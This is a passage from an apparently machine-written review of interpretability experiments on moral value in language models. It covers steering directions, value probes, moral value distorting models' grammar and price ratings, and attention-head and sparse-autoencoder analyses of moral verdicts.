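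These features fit well with a direction that represents a text's topic. A text about healthy eating relates to care without necessarily judging anyone. A feature could also respond to a cue word such as "morally" instead of to moral content, a possibility that Liga and colleagues examine separately.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues steered the models along them during a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell steadily with the strength of steering at the best layer. Steering with the ten sparse features usually worked at least as well in the four models where the researchers tried it. The main result covers only the matching score, so it doesn't show that steering with a care direction leaves the fairness score unchanged. A direction that simply pushed the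 model toward high ratings could also produce this result.

In a more informative second experiment, Yu and colleagues built a direction from authority to care and steered models along it as they answered a questionnaire about general values. They expected steering towards care to raise values such as benevolence and lower others such as conformity. After correction for any tendency to give high or low ratings throughout, the values moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, which a preference for high ratings would not explain. The models' stated political views moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 cases.

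Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating one moral foundation's direction in OLMo-2 7B disturbed the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than those about the others. However, this preliminary check included no random directions for comparison.

### Probes for ten specific values

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes for ten values in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The values included equality and integrity, which are plainly moral, and curiosity, rest and satiety (having had enough to eat), which need not be. GPT-4o wrote sentences that were relevant or irrelevant to each value. The models then explained the sentences, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each word of the explanations was to the value. The probes learned to predict these ratings, so they tracked what a text was about rather than whether it was good or bad.

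Each probe gave higher readings for texts about its own value than for texts about the other nine. This also held for reasoning about decisions and for stories that never named the value, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic. The models therefore distinguish integrity from curiosity, but they distinguish curiosity from rest in the same way, so this result doesn't set the moral values apart from the others. The test also compared the probes' readings, which may differ even when the directions share a large component.

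Steering along the probes' directions changed decisions. When Zhang and colleagues added the equality direction to Qwen3-8B, the model became more likely to judge an event relevant to equality and to choose the option that favoured it. A topic direction can thus affect what a model does without representing a verdict, perhaps by changing which considerations influence its choices, so a change in moral choices under steering is not enough to identify a verdict direction.

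The same steering had no clear effect on whether the model judged abstract descriptions of equality to be relevant to equality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that the model was already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, so steering had little room to change its judgments. They had removed such clear-cut cases from the tests with concrete events and decisions, so the difference may come mainly from the choice of examples.

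## Testing whether moral value distorts other judgments

A behavioural experiment can test whether a model's judgment of one kind of value depends on another. Suppose a researcher adds the same number of grammatical mistakes to a sentence about donating a kidney and a sentence about selling fake medicine. The morality of the acts has no bearing on the grammar. If a model still rates the fake-medicine sentence as less grammatical, moral value is probably affecting its judgment of grammar, as it would if the two shared a representation. Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement.

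### Sentences that vary in two ways independently

The researchers chose 17 acts: seven good, seven bad and three neutral, such as taking the elevator instead of the stairs. They wrote each act in four versions, from no grammatical errors to four or more, which made 68 sentences. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and a different group for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to +10.

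| Sentence | Average grammar rating | Average moral rating |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

Across the whole set, the two human ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so people had no trouble keeping grammar and morality apart.

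A second set of 68 sentences paired the same acts with objects at four price levels. For example, a narrator who is donating a kidney notices the nurse's watch, which is a Casio ($25), a Seiko ($450), an Omega ($7,500) or a more expensive Patek Philippe. The researchers compared the models' ratings with retail prices on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the price by ten. They did not ask people to estimate the prices, so it is unknown whether people would also undervalue a clock or other object near a criminal.

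Each model rated the sentences ten at a time, also from −10 to +10, with separate prompts for morality, grammar and price.

### Which judgments moved with morality

Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages, although the printed sentence has a small mistake. The table shows how widespread such cases are in some of the models.

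| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and true price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
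| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Morality and grammar are almost unrelated in these sentences, so squaring each one's correlation with the grammar ratings gives roughly the share of variation it accounts for. In Qwen2.5 7B, grammar accounts for about half the variation in grammar ratings and morality for about a fifth. The model's own moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The large closed models show almost no sign of this distortion.

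Morality distorted price judgments more. It accounts for about half the variation in Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings, while true price accounts for less than a tenth. When the model rated the objects without the sentences, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with true prices, so it could roughly estimate what they cost. The effect on price also appeared in some smaller closed models whose grammar ratings were sound, including GPT-5.4 Nano and, more weakly, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

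The distortions in price and grammar ratings don't reliably occur together. Moral value distorted Qwen3 14B's price ratings but not its grammar ratings, and Gemma 3 27B showed nearly the reverse pattern. If a single axis of goodness determined every rating, a model with distorted price ratings should usually have distorted grammar ratings too.

The influence also ran in one direction. An immoral act could make a sentence seem ungrammatical or a watch seem cheap to the models, but bad grammar did not make kidney donation seem immoral. In every language model tested, moral ratings correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.91 or higher, and usually at 0.98. They correlated with grammar at about 0.05, the same as in people, and their correlation with price was close to zero.

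The sentences may exaggerate this asymmetry because most describe extreme acts, such as rescuing a child from a fire or attacking a crowded venue. If mistakes in the text lowered each moral rating by half a point, the correlation with human ratings would hardly change. Contested acts, such as telling a white lie, would be a more sensitive test of whether grammar affects moral judgment.

### Finding the overlap in hidden states

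To look for the source of the distortion, Cho and colleagues built a vector for each kind of value from 48 pairs of examples. The moral pairs set heroic acts against atrocities, the grammatical pairs set correct sentences against incorrect ones, and the economic pairs set luxuries against cheap goods, such as a Fabergé egg against a plastic Easter egg. Each vector *v* is the average hidden state at the last token of the better examples minus the average for the worse ones, scaled to length one. The researchers then measured the 68 test sentences' positions along each vector. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical vectors correlated at 0.75, although the sentences' morality and grammar were independent. The morality of the act affected a sentence's position along both vectors, but grammatical mistakes affected only its position along the grammatical vector.

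Two overlapping directions can produce this one-way influence, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. For example, a model's hidden states might contain two numbers, the first for moral content and the second for grammatical correctness. If its moral direction is (1, 0) and its grammar direction is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Moral position | Grammar position | Grammar position after ablating the moral direction |
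|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, correct | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Kidney, with errors | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Fake medicine, correct | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fake medicine, with errors | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2.6 | −0.8 |

Grammatical mistakes change only the second number, so they don't affect a sentence's position on the moral direction. But the first number, which moral content changes, also partly determines the sentence's position on the grammar direction. As a result, the garbled kidney sentence ranks above the correct sentence about fake medicine on grammar. Ablating the moral direction sets the first number to zero, so positions on the grammar direction then depend only on grammar.

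The asymmetry is clearer in the models' ratings than in their hidden states. In layer 9 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the supposedly moral vector varied significantly with grammatical errors but not with morality. Morality became the main influence from about layer 15 onwards. In Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, grammatical errors had some effect on moral positions even at the layers where the overlap was strongest.

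The results for price are harder to interpret. In early layers, sentences' positions along the moral and economic vectors had modest positive correlations, such as 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B. In the middle layers the correlations were negative, reaching −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B, −0.56 in Mistral Small and −0.47 in Gemma-2 9B. Sentences about good acts lay towards the cheap end of the economic vector in these middle layers, yet the models rated the objects in those sentences as more expensive. The middle-layer economic vector therefore can't be a simple readout of the price rating the model is about to give.

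The way the researchers built the economic vector may partly explain this result. Superyachts and private islands are more extravagant than camping tents and paper aeroplanes, as well as more expensive, and a direction for extravagance could well run opposite to one for self-sacrifice. At the early layer of Qwen2.5 7B where the positive correlation appeared, positions along the economic vector didn't vary significantly with the objects' price level, so the vector was a poor measure of price in these sentences.

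### Reversing the moral vector

Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral vector while the models were rating sentences. They used "double ablation", which subtracts the component along the vector twice:

*h*′ = *h* − 2(*h* · *v*)*v*.

This reverses the sign of the position along *v* instead of setting it to zero. With the earlier hidden state *h* = (2, 1) and direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the position is 2, so the new state is (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), whose position is −2. The researchers chose this version because it disrupted the targeted judgments more consistently and selectively. They applied it to every token, one layer at a time.

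In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the intervention lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. But it raised the correlation between price ratings and true prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and brought grammar ratings closer to human ones. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results. Ratings of animal size, which served as a control, did not change.

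The strongest evidence in the experiment is that disturbing a moral vector made the model better at pricing watches. Worse pricing alone would prove little, but an improvement is much harder to explain as an accident. Moral information was probably interfering with the price judgment, and the model still had usable information about price.

This pattern counts against a single evaluation axis, because reversing that axis should have damaged all three judgments. It also counts against fully separate machinery, because changing a purely moral component should not have affected judgments of grammar or price. The results best fit representations that overlap but can be separated. Models can represent grammatical quality and price separately from moral value, but in some models moral value distorts the other two before they affect the answer.

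Describing the intervention as removing moral information is misleading, though, because a reversed position carries all the information of the original. In the two-number model, double ablation would reverse the bias, which would be no improvement. The correct sentence about fake medicine would score 2.6 for grammar and the correct kidney sentence −1.0.

The real models may have improved because they also encode moral information in directions that the estimated vector misses, and reversing the part along the vector could cancel some of the rest. The moral ratings support this explanation. If a model's ratings depended only on this vector, reversing it should have produced a strong negative correlation with human ratings, but the correlation remained at 0.68. The vector therefore captures only part of what the model uses to judge morality, and probably not most of it.

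### Rival explanations for the distortion

A model might give unfamiliar sentences low grammar ratings, and it has seen few sentences about executing an attack to maximise casualties. But people seldom write about donating a kidney to a stranger either, while they often write about taking the elevator. Unfamiliarity therefore predicts that neutral sentences will score highest, not that good acts will score higher than bad ones. Unfamiliarity could still have affected the moral vector, because the atrocities used to build it, which included a swarm of nanobots and a nuclear explosion in the Mariana Trench, were much stranger than the heroic acts.

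Model size explains some of the price results but not the grammar results. In the Gemma 3 family, the correlation between price ratings and morality fell from 0.89 at 4 billion parameters to 0.14 at 27 billion, while the correlation between grammar ratings and morality stayed at about 0.4. GPT-OSS 20B showed neither distortion, while the larger Qwen2.5 72B showed both. GPT-OSS has open weights, so the difference isn't simply between open and closed models either. The published comparison doesn't show why some models show less distortion.

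Post-training is not necessary for the overlap. The researchers could not use ratings to test base models, which handle rating tasks badly, but they found related moral, grammatical and economic positions in the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were statistically indistinguishable before and after instruction tuning. In Mistral Small, they differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers compared. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a difference greater than 1 means the two versions had correlations of opposite sign. Later training can therefore change the relationship a great deal.

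Cho and colleagues suspect that the cause is ordinary language, in which people use "good" to describe deeds, meals and sentences alike. They suggest that this overlap may also underlie emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour leads to other kinds. Results from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, fit this account. The researchers built directions in an OpenAI embedding model by taking phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "well written" and subtracting their opposites. The moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.04 between either one and a control direction for physical movement. Positions along the grammatical direction followed human moral ratings (0.68) far better than human grammar ratings (0.14).

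*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) presents a more general version of the same idea. It reports that moving a token along one semantic direction also shifts other features, in proportion to their cosine similarity with that direction. It concludes that features are entangled in models much as they are in human language, which makes some spillover between kinds of value unsurprising. But a shared word such as "good" links morality and grammar equally in both directions, so it doesn't by itself explain why the influence ran mainly one way.

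It is harder to rule out that a model gives low numbers to anything unpleasant, whatever the question. All three tasks used the same scale from −10 to +10, on which negative numbers suggest disapproval even when the question is about price. Under the price prompt, the model also had to rate "the sentence" by the value of the purchasable good in it. In the sentence about counterfeit medicine sold beside a clock, the medicine is a purchasable good too, so a weak model could easily have rated the medicine instead of the clock.

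Research on essay marking gives a reason to take rating habits seriously. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays on several separate qualities and found a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influenced every score. Asking about each quality in a separate call halved the effect, and there was no credible evidence that it was stronger in the models than in trained human markers. Cho and colleagues already asked about morality, grammar and price separately, so giving the ratings in a single reply can't have caused their result, but a general impression could still have influenced the ratings.

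Reversing the question by asking a model to count grammatical mistakes would help to separate the explanations. A model that merely tends to give unpleasant sentences low numbers would report fewer mistakes in them, while a model would report more if morality actually affects its judgment of grammar.

Non-moral context can also affect price judgments. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, showed models photographs of one necklace, which had cost $2.43. Claude Fable 5 valued it 3.3 times as highly when the wearer was in formal clothes against a wood-panelled wall as when she was in casual clothes in a recycling yard. When Lee described the settings in words instead, all six models tested priced the necklace at least twice as high in the formal setting. The experiment used only one necklace and about ten sessions per condition, and the written descriptions differed in more than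 the setting. Models could also reasonably use context to guess the price of an unidentified necklace, whereas the price of an Omega Speedmaster does not depend on who is standing next to it. Still, some of the influence that Cho and colleagues attribute to moral value may come from a broader tendency to price objects by their surroundings.

### Moral value and good fortune

The first work on entanglement compared morality with hedonic value, which is how pleasant or advantageous something is for the person concerned. Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023), in *Value as Semantic Embedding*, extracted both kinds of value from GPT-3.5 embeddings. Each was separable from an unrelated control attribute, but the two were deeply entangled. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although neither event is a moral achievement or failing.

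In this case the moral measure was inaccurate, unlike the moral ratings in the later experiment. This measure was based on positions in an embedding, whereas the later ratings were answers to questions about morality. Pleasantness is also more similar to morality than grammar or price is, so a model that easily distinguishes a kind act from a grammatical sentence might still confuse a kind act with a happy event.

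The later sentences reduce one form of this confusion. The narrator usually gives something up to do good, such as a kidney or retirement savings, and several of the bad acts bring the narrator money or credit. The moral vector therefore probably did not work by tracking the narrator's good fortune. It could still have tracked how pleasant the scene is as a whole, because the victims of the bad acts suffer and the beneficiaries of the good ones are rescued.

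Pairs like the one about the village raffle could separate the two. Liga and colleagues wrote 66 such pairs, using the same sentence templates as their moral pairs. They kept the 58 that passed a check by three language models and used them to study the components that carry a verdict in 14 models.

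## Tracing the components that produce a moral verdict

The raffle pairs come from the most direct test so far of whether language models have separate components for moral judgment. Liga and colleagues found attention heads that change a model's answer when a phrase changes from a good act to a bad one. They then checked whether those heads matter more for moral verdicts than for verdicts about manners, prudence, craftsmanship or evidence.

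An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers shows why that comparison is needed. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 284 pairs of prompts, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they picked the neurons in two late layers whose activity differed most between the two prompts, and nudged their activity at the last token. Nudging five neurons per layer made words like "acceptable" more probable relative to words like "wrong" on every pair, and the opposite nudge undid the change. When they steered ten layers at once in a related test, completions of neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is" did not change.

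Liga and Yu's experiment is weak evidence that the model has a handful of moral neurons, because the test was easy to pass. They set the sign of each nudge by first trying it on the pair being tested, so almost any neuron with some influence on the answer would have passed, and they tried no random neurons for comparison. They also chose the steering strength using the pairs whose results they reported. Most importantly, testing the nudge on a prompt about a capital city can't establish whether the neurons are specific to morality, because the same nudge might also have changed a verdict on a rude remark.

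Automated descriptions of neurons also don't show whether those neurons influence a moral verdict. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a tool to pick out neurons on 54 moral prompts and describe them in words. About 5% of these neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of that group was typically third by activity in trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues point out that only an intervention can establish whether the neurons affect the verdict.

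### What a "moral" component could respond to

The prompt "Mocking a crying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct (as a prompt about manners would), and contains the word "morally". An attention head that changes the answer could depend on any of these properties. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of results when researchers vary the phrase "Mocking a crying child" and the last word separately.

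| If the head responds to | Its role when the prompt ends in "morally" | Its role without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger for moral phrases than for any others | The same pattern |
| Any standard of conduct | Equal for moral phrases and phrases about other norms, smaller for phrases about things | The same pattern |
| The word "morally" | About equal for every phrase | Small for every phrase |

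Liga and colleagues included the other norms because psychologists disagree about moral and conventional rules. Of the earlier studies of models' internals that they cite, only Yu and colleagues' compared moral content with another kind of norm, and it examined directions and features rather than attention heads.

A Claude model drafted the new phrase pairs, whose two versions differ by one to three tokens. Five people who did not know the intended categories then rated 242 of the pairs. They said which version was better and whether the phrase judged anyone's conduct, and they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between the versions involved each of five standards. A pair stayed in the experiment only if at least four of the five people chose the intended better version and identified the intended kind of standard. Among the 227 pairs that passed, the average rating for morality was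 2.8 on the moral pairs and 0.2 on the pairs about other norms.

| Category | Pairs kept | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host of a party | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming the hedges of a historic mansion | Hacking the hedges |
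| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

In the main tests, each phrase followed two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad. These sentences encourage the model to continue with an evaluative word. The prompt then ended in either "is morally" or just "is". Each phrase's score was the total probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. The model's preference for the better of two versions of a phrase is the difference between their scores.

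They ran the pairs through Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, a Gemma model with 2 billion, and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Before running any model on the new pairs, they wrote down their main hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result.

### Measuring one head's share

The measurement uses activation patching. A head's effect, *e*, is how much the worse version's score changes when the researchers copy in that head's output from the better version. After repeating the procedure for every head, they divide the size of each effect by the total:

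share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / (sum of |*e*| over all heads).

The share of a group of heads is the sum of their shares. Dividing the group's average share on moral pairs by its average share on pairs about other norms gives a ratio, which is above 1 if the heads matter more for morality. For example, a model with only three heads might give these results:

| | Effect, moral pair | Share, moral pair | Effect, manners pair | Share, manners pair | Ratio of shares |
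|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.20 | 50% | 0.06 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Head B | 0.12 | 30% | 0.03 | 25% | 1.2 |
| Head C | 0.08 | 20% | 0.03 | 25% | 0.8 |

Head A contributes half of the total effect on both the moral pair and the manners pair. Its raw effect is more than three times as large on the moral pair, but every head has a larger effect on that pair.

Real models behave similarly. In a preliminary search with 73 older moral pairs and 32 control pairs, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger raw effects on the moral pairs. In the base Qwen2.5-3B, the leading head's raw effect was 87 times as large on moral pairs as on controls, but its share was only 3.8 times as large. The inflation of raw effects disappeared in Llama-3.2-1B when the controls were about other norms and used the same wording as the moral pairs.

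Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that showed the largest difference between moral and control pairs in this search. If the models had specifically moral heads, some would likely be in this group. The researchers tested the ten heads only on the new pairs, because a head that scores highly on one set of examples often does so partly by luck.

Using separate test pairs doesn't remove every bias. Any two sets of phrases divide the effect among the heads a little differently, so heads chosen on moral pairs may account for more of the effect on new moral pairs than on other pairs, even if they don't respond to morality. The researchers therefore also chose heads on pairs about other norms and measured how much more of the effect those heads accounted for in their own category. Only a larger difference for the heads chosen on moral pairs would point to moral content.

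### A circuit for every kind of verdict

With "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads had the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. Both ratios fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as showing no meaningful specificity. They borrowed this range from tests of whether two drugs are equivalent.

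The heads do not depend on the word "morally" either, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general evaluation circuit, a group of connected components that the models use for every standard tested.

The ratio was similar for the other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, it was 0.95 against etiquette, 0.99 against epistemic standards, 1.05 against prudence and 1.09 against aesthetics, and all four intervals included 1.

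The evidence is weaker for any single model. Ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with "morally" and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it. The interval was entirely within the chosen range for eight of the 14 models with the word and for five without it. No model's interval was entirely above the range in either case.

One variation, which dropped the two opening sentences and kept "is morally", did produce a slight preference for moral pairs, raising the ratio to 1.12 (1.05 to 1.18). The ratio was 1.08 with "is socially", so most of this preference does not require a moral word.

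The researchers also tested whether they had picked the wrong heads. They chose ten new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, over many random splits. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, while heads chosen on other norms favoured pairs about those norms by 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Selecting on moral pairs therefore did not uncover a group of moral heads.

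The circuit's role extends beyond judging conduct. The original ten heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs. Without "morally" in the prompt, their share was the same on pairs about good and bad fortune, such as winning a raffle, as on pairs about norms (a ratio of 1.00), so the difference was between phrases about people and phrases about things. With "morally", the fortune pairs fell about halfway between the norm pairs and the descriptive pairs. Even for phrases about things, the ten heads had about four times the share of random heads.

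### What the models lose without the heads

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the ten heads by replacing the heads' output with its average over all prompts, which removes the information the heads carry about a particular phrase.

| | Moral preference lost | Preference lost on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| With "morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Without "morally" | 18% | 21% |

These are medians across the models. Removing ten random heads caused a loss of about 1% on average. In 10 of the 14 models, the loss on moral pairs was greater than the loss from any of 20 random sets. The base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B are poor tests because removing some random sets also eliminated their preferences.

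About four-fifths of the moral preference remained, so the ten heads are only part of the circuit. Intervening on a set of ten heads chosen for the size of their share removed more of the preference, a median of 41% with "morally". Backup heads may also account for some of what remained.

The result also holds for 400 one-sentence scenarios that the researchers took from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of situations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. One acceptable scenario is "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people", and an unacceptable one describes smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads shrank the difference between the two groups' average scores by 37 to 39% across three prompts. Removing random heads shrank it by 1 to 3%.

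The models could still mostly tell the scenarios apart. With "morally" in the prompt, the median AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, so the heads affect the strength of a verdict much more than its direction. Every scenario was moral, so the test shows that moral judgment in ordinary sentences depends on the heads, but not whether it depends on them more than judgment about other norms does.

At the last token, a median of 28% of the heads' attention goes to the words "is morally", compared with 15% for an average head. The heads also attend more than average to the words that distinguish the better version from the worse one. Their direct contribution to the answer words is only about 2% of the total, so they act mainly through later components. These measurements are nearly identical for moral pairs and pairs about other norms.

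The verdict also forms at about the same stage for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the better version into the worse one, one layer at a time, to find the first layer where this restored half of the preference. That layer was about halfway through the network without "morally" in the prompt and about two-thirds of the way through with it. With "morally" in the prompt, the layers for the two kinds of pairs were the same or one apart in 13 of the 14 models. A separate moral computation could still run in parallel within those layers, but the timing provides no evidence of one.

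### How closely the verdict directions align

Equal shares could arise even if the heads encoded the two kinds of verdict differently, so the researchers built one verdict direction from the moral pairs and another from the pairs about other norms. Three-quarters of the way through the network, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across models (angles of about 44 to 20 degrees). A direction built from descriptive pairs was nearly as close, at 0.62 to 0.88.

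These figures are higher than most of those Lu and colleagues found between value statements and single words, perhaps because all the phrase pairs had the same format. Estimation noise lowers a cosine, so even a cosine of 0.72 could occur without any part of the direction being specifically moral. In the steering experiment described earlier, a direction built from moral and other norms together also shifted every kind of verdict in all 14 models.

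In the late layers of every model, individual neurons also responded similarly to moral pairs and pairs about other norms. The average change in each neuron's activity from the better to the worse version had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.94 between the two kinds of pairs.

As in the steering experiment, part of the agreement could come from a tendency late in the network to choose favourable words, rather than from a common measure of goodness. This explanation is less plausible for the heads' results, because the heads act earlier and have little direct effect on the answer words.

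### Features that detect the word "morally"

Sparse autoencoders gave misleading results at first. Liga and colleagues used 14 of them, covering seven of the models, and found 37 to 222 features in each that separated moral from neutral prompts. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically". In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers swapped the last words and measured the average activation of 91 such features.

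| Phrase | Original ending | After swapping the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 ("morally") | 0.007 ("typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 (usually "typically") | 0.096 ("morally") |

The features respond mostly to the final word, "morally". On the new pairs, descriptive prompts such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral prompts did. Removing "morally" from the moral prompts reduced activation to between 1 and 33% of its original level.

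Other sentence endings confirmed the pattern. In the autoencoders for layer 7 and deeper, ending with "ethically" typically activated the features about 80% as strongly as ending with "morally", while "socially" reached 50% and "logically" 31%. A sentence that opened with "Morally speaking" but ended with "is" reached only 18%, close to the 16% for a sentence with no such word. The features respond to the word at the measured position, and most strongly to a moral word.

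This mistake is easy to make in other areas too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes features that separate reasoning from other text because reasoning often contains words like "wait". Steering with such a feature can make a model write "wait" more often, which may go along with more backtracking, so a successful steering experiment could reinforce the mistaken belief that the feature represents reasoning. Researchers could just as easily conclude that a feature for the word "morally" represents moral judgment.

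A smaller set of features responded more to moral content than to other norms. To judge whether this set was unusually large, the researchers compared it with the number of features that separated two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. By this measure, morality stood out in 12 of the 14 autoencoders when the prompt included "morally", but in only three when it didn't. Part of the effect may come from how well the prompt word suits the phrases. When the prompt ended in "socially", etiquette stood out from the other non-moral norms in five autoencoders, compared with none for "morally".

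The autoencoders are also poorly suited to this question. They reconstruct each hidden state fairly well but miss most of the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase, and the verdict depends on that difference. Failing to find a moral feature with them is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

### What remains specific to morality

The models use a shared circuit for their verdicts, but they can distinguish the standards. The researchers ended the prompt with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "beauty" and "evidence". After five example sentences, each model gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, accuracy was 54 to 76%.

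They next tested whether the models represent the standard without being prompted for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from a middle layer's hidden state which words the model will later give high probability. The lens approximates the remaining layers with a single linear step. For prompts that ended in "is", the lens's probability for moral words separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

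The lens also provides a moral topic direction, which distinguishes moral words from words for the other standards. Removing this direction, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. Either change weakened verdicts about other norms by about half as much or not at all, and hardly affected descriptive verdicts. The direction came from vocabulary and not from the test phrases, so it could not have been chosen to suit them. When the prompt already contained "morally", however, the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

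A classifier trained on the combined output of the ten heads identified which of the five standards a pair belonged to in 83% of cases. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so information about the standard is widespread in the network. Although the ten heads carry this information, their share of the effect is the same for every standard.

Liga and colleagues use the seatbelt pairs and others like them, which they call "twins", to test whether the models register the moral standard or only topics that often accompany it. The two members of a pair usually differ only in who bears the consequence. A classifier trained on the main pairs and applied to 35 twins without retraining picked out the moral twin about 90% of the time.

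In their verdicts, the models also often treated harm to others as worse than the same harm to oneself. On the 23 twins that passed a stricter check, their preference for the better version was significantly larger for the moral twin in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly smaller in none.

Tests on the twins also showed that some neurons that had looked moral were not specific to moral verdicts. In four Llama models, removing the 25 neurons per layer that best separated moral pairs from other norms weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and barely changed verdicts on the other norms. But on the twins in Llama-3.2-1B, the same procedure weakened moral verdicts by 5.9% and prudential verdicts by 5.4%. The neurons appear to respond mainly to the kind of situation, regardless of who gets hurt. Even a comparison with other norms would have mislabelled them as moral, because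 the main pairs differ in subject matter as well as in the standard applied.

Of the three hypotheses, the results best fit a shared route plus moral information. If moral judgment had separate machinery, the ten heads should have had a ratio well above 1, or the machinery should have shown up in the heads chosen on the new pairs. A single axis for everything would not explain why removing a topic direction weakens moral verdicts in particular. That effect is small, though, so information that a matter is moral seems to contribute far less to a model's verdict than the shared circuit does.

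### How far the findings reach

The comparison of shares is the best-supported result, because the researchers planned it in advance and used pairs that people had validated. The ablations, twins and lens experiments were exploratory. Three language models, not people, checked the twins and the pairs about good and bad fortune. These models would have kept 14 of the 15 main pairs that the human annotators rejected, so a few of the pairs that only the models checked may not be clear enough.

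All the phrases are short and in English, and the ETHICS scenarios are single sentences. The instruction-tuned models received plain text to complete instead of their usual chat format, so the experiment didn't test how they judge conduct in a conversation. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. Larger models may be organised differently, since Cho and colleagues found much less interference between kinds of value in the large closed models they tested.

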